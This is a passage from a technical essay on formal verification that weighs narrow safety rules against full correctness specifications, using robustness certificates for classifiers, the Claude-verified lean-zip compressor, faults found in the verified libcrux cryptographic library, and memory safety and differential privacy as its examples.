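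Other proposals have the same difficulty. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the regions they could verify around known images were too small to cover new test images. They suggested grouping images by which of the network's units are active, and these activation patterns covered 84% of MNIST. But the patterns come from the network being tested, so if it confuses two digits, the specification may too. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies stability under changes to an image generator's settings, or to a list of concepts the image contains, instead of changes to the image's pixels, but someone still has to decide how many concepts can change before the label should change.

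### What a certificate promises

Certification guarantees only stability. Its defenders can say this in reply to critics, but it is also the main criticism that Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make in *Position*. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, whether or not the label is right, so even an image that an attacker has already altered can have one.

They illustrate this with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and counts the labels the classifier gives. If there are two labels and the more common one appears with frequency p, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A classifier that answers "cat" 75% of the time, whatever the image, therefore has a certified radius of about 0.67σ.

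This defence works for individual certificates, but not for certified accuracy, which treats an unchanged label as a correct one. It also fails where ε exceeds ε\*(x), because keeping the same label there is itself the error.

Allowing the classifier to answer "don't know" is more promising. Cullen and colleagues describe a version of the rule that requires any two images within ε of each other to get the same label, unless the classifier abstains on at least one. Without abstention, this rule would force the classifier to give every image the same label, since anyone can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε. With abstention, a classifier could answer "dark" below 0.50, "don't know" from 0.50 to 0.60, and "bright" above that. No answer is wrong, but images in the middle range go unlabeled. This removes the conflict, provided that whatever uses the classifier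 has a safe response to "don't know". It doesn't ensure that the other answers are right, because a classifier that always answers "cat" still satisfies the rule.

### Robust classifiers and people in 2026

Classifiers trained for robustness still don't draw the line between classes where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which two of them confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with them about half the time. This is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it seems, because every choice matched exactly one of the two, so the average had to be 50%.

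A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. Their labels matched people's 67% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These networks had been trained for robustness rather than proved robust, but the result suggests that stable answers don't guarantee that a classifier labels images as people do.

Some errors involve no change to the image. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a genuine photograph presented as evidence of a different event. Because the pixels are unchanged, a robustness proof does not cover this error, however large its radius. The survey calls this a specification problem before it is a verification problem.

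The same is true of the altered digits, and Zave and Jackson's condition shows where the mistake is. The requirement R is that the classifier never mislabels an altered image. The specification M is that it labels the original correctly and never changes its answer within ε. M implies R only under the environment assumption E that every image within ε shows the same thing as the original. When E is false, M contradicts R. M is short and precise, and computers can prove that a network satisfies it, but when ε is 0.4, any network that does so must misread some version of almost every digit.

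## Programs with full correctness proofs, and what their specifications missed

Narrow rules can fail in all the ways described so far and still be the better choice if complete specifications fail more often or do more damage. A fair comparison requires looking at programs that people have tried to prove fully correct. These are mostly compression programs, cryptographic libraries and compilers, because somebody had already written down in detail what such software should do.

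### A compression program that Claude proved correct

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a great deal of other software contains it. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura describes how an engineer had Anthropic's model Claude convert it to Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. De Moura is Lean's chief architect. Claude first wrote a readable version, called lean-zip, then ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then proved theorems about it, all with little human guidance. The main theorem covers any data and any compression level:

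size(data) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Any data smaller than a gigabyte is therefore unchanged after compression and decompression. De Moura calls the size limit a by-product of the proof, because Claude needed some bound and picked one that worked.

This is a strong guarantee, but on its own it isn't full functional correctness. A compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the theorem, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself compressed, not files made by another program or constructed by an attacker. Further theorems cover parts of the process, such as the checksums, and the tests give some evidence about the rest.

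To get a complete specification with little effort, De Moura recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct and proving that the fast one always gives the same result. The proof covers every input, but the fast program inherits any mistake in the slow one.

In slides from June, Lean (2026) gave a revised theorem in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the guarantee holds whenever the data fits within it. Such a limit is useful against a "zip bomb", a small file that expands until it fills the computer's memory. But the theorem covers only data that fits within the limit, so a decompressor that ignored the limit would also satisfy it.

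### 105 million attempts to break it

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes using another Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip. The blogger first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. For about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered files and detect crashes. It also wrote 48 attack files by hand, modelled on known weaknesses in zlib.

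Testing found no memory errors in 105,823,818 runs of the C code that Lean generated from lean-zip, but it did find two other faults. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

The first was a denial of service, meaning an attacker can stop the program from working. A ZIP archive states the compressed size of each file inside it. lean-zip tried to allocate that much memory without checking that the archive was large enough to contain such a file. The tiny archive listed a file size of several exabytes, so the program ran out of memory and crashed. The fault doesn't contradict any proof, because it was in the archive parser, and nobody had proved any theorems about that part of the program.

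The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n. If n is the largest number that a 64-bit computer can represent, the sum wraps round:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read the file into them as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1. This buffer overflow, a write past the end of reserved memory, affected every version of Lean 4 released by then. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April that makes such a request end in an out-of-memory error. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the proofs about lean-zip relied on a false environment assumption E, that the runtime handles memory correctly.

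The missing clause for the archive parser is a prohibition that fits on one line. Let n be the number of bytes the parser asks to read, and r the number of bytes left in the archive. In every state of every run:

n ≤ r

This rule is a nearly ideal prohibition because both numbers are inside the program and the rule rejects no intact archive, since a compressed file can't be longer than the archive that contains it. It would also have kept the oversized request from reaching the faulty runtime, so one line would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip. Other Lean programs would still have had the overflow.

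A full functional specification might have missed the crash. Suppose the specification requires the parser to return the contents of every valid archive and an error for every invalid one. Lean's logic treats memory as unlimited, so a parser that requests several exabytes, detects that the file is too short and returns an error would satisfy the specification. The proof would succeed even though the real program would crash.

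### Thirteen faults in a verified cryptographic library

The cryptographic software company Cryspen has verified many of the core modules of libcrux, a Rust library. Some libcrux code protects messages in the Signal app. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in the formal specifications and proofs. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and so has an interest in faults that proofs miss, but most of the vulnerabilities are easy to confirm from the code.

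Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) details the first faults. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) adds two, both in the code for ML-DSA, a digital signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. The table roughly sorts the nine faults in unproved code by whether a short prohibition would have excluded them.

| Fault | Short prohibition that excludes it |
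|---|---|
| A message counter wraps round to zero after 2³² messages, so nonces repeat | Never encrypt two messages with the same key and nonce |
| An attacker can force the shared secret to be all zeros | Never derive a key from an all-zero secret |
| One malformed message crashes the program | Never crash, whatever the input |
| The signature checker uses a limit about twice as large as it should be | Never accept a signature whose numbers reach the correct limit |
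| The signature checker skips the last of a series of counts | Never accept a count above the maximum |
| Anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one without the key | Never accept the larger of the two equivalent values |
| Key generation throws away five bits of randomness | None that anyone would naturally write |
| A hash function gives wrong results on some processors | None |
| Byte order differs between versions for different processors | None |

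In the last three cases the program computes the wrong output. The rule that excludes them is that the output must match the standard, which is full functional correctness for that function. Someone could write the rule "never alter the random seed before hashing it" to catch the lost randomness, but only after imagining that mistake.

The first six support the proponents, but the published standards already contained at least four of the six rules. For WPA2, by contrast, nobody working on the handshake had written down the missing rule about nonces. The standard behind hpke-rs requires implementations to check for an all-zero secret and to stop before the counter runs out, and the ML-DSA standard gives both of the checks on signatures. The libraries lacked a proof that their code obeyed these rules. The sixth rule is more debatable. Bitcoin needs it because a second valid signature can change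 a transaction's identifier, but not every use of signatures does.

In two of the six cases, the programmers had tried to enforce the rule, but their checks were vacuous. hpke-rs compared its 32-bit counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. In the version of ML-DSA with the smallest keys, the numbers in a signature can't exceed 131,072 in magnitude, and the check should have rejected anything from 130,994 upwards. A doubled constant raised the threshold to 262,066, so the check could never reject anything. A reader could easily miss either mistake because the check is there and looks right. One test with a signature just above the correct limit would have exposed the doubled constant.

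RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the severity of the repeated nonces at 9.3 out of 10, but an application would have to encrypt more than four billion messages in one session before the counter wrapped.

### When the full specification was wrong

The four remaining faults matter more for the comparison because they are errors in the formal work itself. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three of them, all in ML-KEM, a standard that lets two computers agree on a key.

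ML-KEM saves space by squeezing numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits. To expand a squeezed number y again, a program calculates 3329·y/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then round down, so the correct formula is:

⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

When rounding during decompression, the specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1,664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329, and somebody had apparently used it for both operations. With d = 1, the specification decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0, and 1 to 2,496 instead of 1,665. Symbolic Software states that the specification disagreed with the standard on every input, which is slightly exaggerated, since with d = 11 both decompress 0 to 0.

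The second fault was a missing step in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM transforms polynomials so that it can multiply them quickly, and the specification added a transformed polynomial to untransformed ones. The third was a false lemma, an intermediate result in a proof. It stated that all the 12-bit numbers a function extracts fit into a single bit, although they range from 0 to 4,095. The lemma was short and stated a narrow property, a limit on the size of an output, but it was still wrong.

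None of the three errors made the running code wrong. The Rust programs for expansion and encryption were correct, and only their specifications were faulty. This suggests an advantage of full specifications that the proponents' case leaves out. A full specification describes the same function a second time, so a mistake in either the code or the specification makes the two disagree, and the proof fails. Anyone who had tried to prove that the correct code expands 0 to 832 would have found the wrong constant. De Moura makes the same point about lean-zip, arguing that wrong assumptions show up as steps nobody can prove.

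A narrower rule can miss this kind of error. If the only requirement had been that an expanded number never exceeds 3,328, a program with the wrong constant would have passed, because both the correct and the incorrect formula satisfy that requirement. Catching the error with a full correctness proof depends on the specification and the program being independent, because a programmer who copies a misunderstanding into both will get a valid proof of the wrong function.

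A correctness guarantee also depends on someone checking the proof. By default, Cryspen's build system accepted the slowest proofs without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the checking on. The project's documentation nevertheless listed a module containing a false lemma as fully verified.

The fourth fault was in the formal description of a processor instruction that the ML-DSA proofs rely on, which multiplied x by x instead of x by y. Nobody noticed because the proof tool didn't use the definition itself, only a set of axioms about multiplication that people had written down without proving. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on these axioms is unsound. That is right in principle, because the axioms contradict the definition and anything can be proved from a contradiction. But the axioms describe ordinary multiplication correctly, so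 proofs that used only them would probably still hold once the definition is corrected. The running code was unaffected, since the real processor multiplies x by y.

### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first batch of reports on 12 February 2026. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that proofs remove whole classes of faults from large parts of a program, so reviewers can concentrate on the rest. Bhargavan added that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM faults the same day.

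Bhargavan's sentence is defensible if "code" means the programs that people run, because none of the four formal faults made verified code give a wrong answer. Symbolic Software has the stronger argument about what Cryspen had promised, because Bhargavan wrote that every change to the repository has to pass verification again before anyone merges it, and this can't have been true of the proofs that the build system skipped. Skipping those proofs seems a worse failing than a wrong constant, since Cryspen would have found the constant by running the proofs in full.

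Symbolic Software also accuses Cryspen of blocking its account, closing its proposed fixes, and then adopting them under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Cryspen (2026) credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults.

Independent testing of the running code has given more favorable results. bshastry ran libcrux's ML-KEM and other implementations on the same inputs about 10 million times and found no disagreement. In May, however, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reported that libcrux's ML-DSA code could accept an invalid signature if an attacker had also generated the key.

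Bhargavan reports figures for HACL\*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. A compiler translates its 245,000 lines of verified source code into C and adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, the team twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found faults in the unverified C, for example in code that handles byte order on unusual processors.

Another weak point is the tool that translates Rust into a form the prover can handle. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five programs that exploit gaps between a Rust program and its translation. Each compiles, passes its tests and translates without a warning, yet has a security flaw. Kobeissi built these programs deliberately, so they show what an attacker or a careless AI could get past the tool, but not how often this happens.

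### Older counts of where the faults were

Earlier studies of verified software found the same pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that Csmith, a program that tests compilers by writing random C programs, had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program being compiled. As kirancodes notes, Csmith found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. All the other compilers had bugs in their optimisation passes. Yang and colleagues used about six years of processor time trying to make the then-current version of CompCert produce wrong code, and failed.

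They did find one gap in CompCert's model of the machine. The formal description of the PowerPC processor left out another short clause, which would have required numbers in instructions to fit in the 16 bits available. As a result, CompCert sometimes produced an instruction with a number that was too large. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected these instructions, so they did no harm.

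Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, but some of the 16 were serious enough to crash servers or give users wrong results.

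Robyn Lutz (1993), at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The dangerous errors came most often from differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings of how the software interacted with the rest of the spacecraft. Nobody had formally verified this software, but the finding suggests that proofs against the written requirements would have missed many of the dangerous errors.

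None of these studies separates prohibitions from positive requirements. Yang and colleagues sorted bugs by compiler and by stage, Fonseca and colleagues by layer, and Lutz by the kind of mistake and whether it was dangerous. Separating the two would be difficult because many rules can be phrased either way, such as the rule that a car must brake within half a second. A study would also need to count the rules that worked. The narrow rules in the Warsaw and Tempe cases drew attention because of accidents, whereas the teams behind HACL\* and CompCert published whole projects, so comparing the failures directly would be biased against narrow rules.

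### Why memory safety works so well

The best case for narrow properties is memory safety, which includes the rule that a program never reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. For an array of n items and an access to item i, counting from zero, the rule is:

0 ≤ i < n

The Heartbleed bug shows why the rule matters. OpenSSL, a library that protects much of the world's web traffic, let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that number. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords and keys. De Moura notes that code reviewers missed the bug for two years.

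lean-zip's archive parser made almost the same mistake, since it also trusted a length that an attacker had supplied. In lean-zip the first result was a crash, and in OpenSSL it was a leak. Apart from the fault in the runtime, Lean's memory rules turned a disaster into a nuisance.

This is due to the language rather than the theorem about compression. The clean fuzzing result also covered the archive parser, which had no theorems, and the testing agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the code's safety to Lean's type system. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and illegal uses of memory, so their 105 million runs are good evidence for the narrow property but much weaker evidence that lean-zip decompresses every file correctly.

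libcrux fits this account too. Rust enforces memory safety by default, and none of Kobeissi's thirteen faults is a memory error. Rust programmers can mark a block of code "unsafe" to switch off some of the checks, and according to Lean, such code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. Part of that is because programmers use unsafe blocks for the most delicate work, but it is also what one would expect if the checks do their job elsewhere.

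This rule is unusually easy to get right. The programming language defines what an array is and how long it is, so i and n mean exactly what the rule says they mean, and no sensor has to estimate them. The same rule applies to every program, so it has to be written correctly only once, and millions of programmers will notice if it's wrong. Strictness does little harm, because a compiler that rejects a harmless program inconveniences one programmer, who can rewrite it. A program that is about to break the rule can usually stop instead.

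The table's rule against crashing is generic in the same way. A rule that counters never wrap around is also generic, and it would have prevented the repeated nonces in hpke-rs. Neither rule requires knowledge of cryptography, and tools can check both in any program. Together they would have excluded two of the nine faults. Short rules would exclude four more, but an expert had to state each of those rules, though only once, in a standard.

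### From arrays to the outside world

If a program takes slightly longer when a bit of a secret key is 1, an attacker who measures its running time can work out the key. Cryptographers therefore want a program's running time to reveal nothing to an attacker. Because this is a rule about the physical world, they replace it with a rule about the code, which is that no branch or memory access may depend on a secret. This rule is nearly as precise as the one for arrays, and tools can prove that a program follows it.

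But Bhargavan explains that a compiler can put such branches back into code written without them, and that Cryspen doesn't prove anything about the timing of the compiled program. Even a proof about the compiled program would assume that the processor takes the same time for each instruction whatever the data. Engineers can narrow the gap between that assumption and reality by measuring real processors.

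Privacy looks like a harder case, because people disagree about what it means, and yet researchers have found a definition that a program can satisfy. Differential privacy applies to programs that publish statistics about people. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. A program M is private to degree ε if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

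When ε is 0.1, the contents of one person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely. The definition expresses a social idea, privacy, using only the program's inputs and outputs. But Ilya Mironov showed that the way computers round decimal numbers could break the guarantee, because the proofs had assumed exact numbers. A team led by Jean-Baptiste Tristan then verified a version that avoids this problem, using more than 12,000 lines of proof in Lean, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service.

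Differential privacy is the most encouraging example of a short rule about a human concern, but it required a new mathematical idea and doesn't set its most important number, ε. When ε is 10, adding one person's record can make a result up to 22,000 times more likely, which protects hardly anyone. The definition also covers only what a person's own record reveals. If a study finds that smokers need more medical care, an insurer can raise the premium of a smoker who never took part, even though the program that published the study satisfies the definition.
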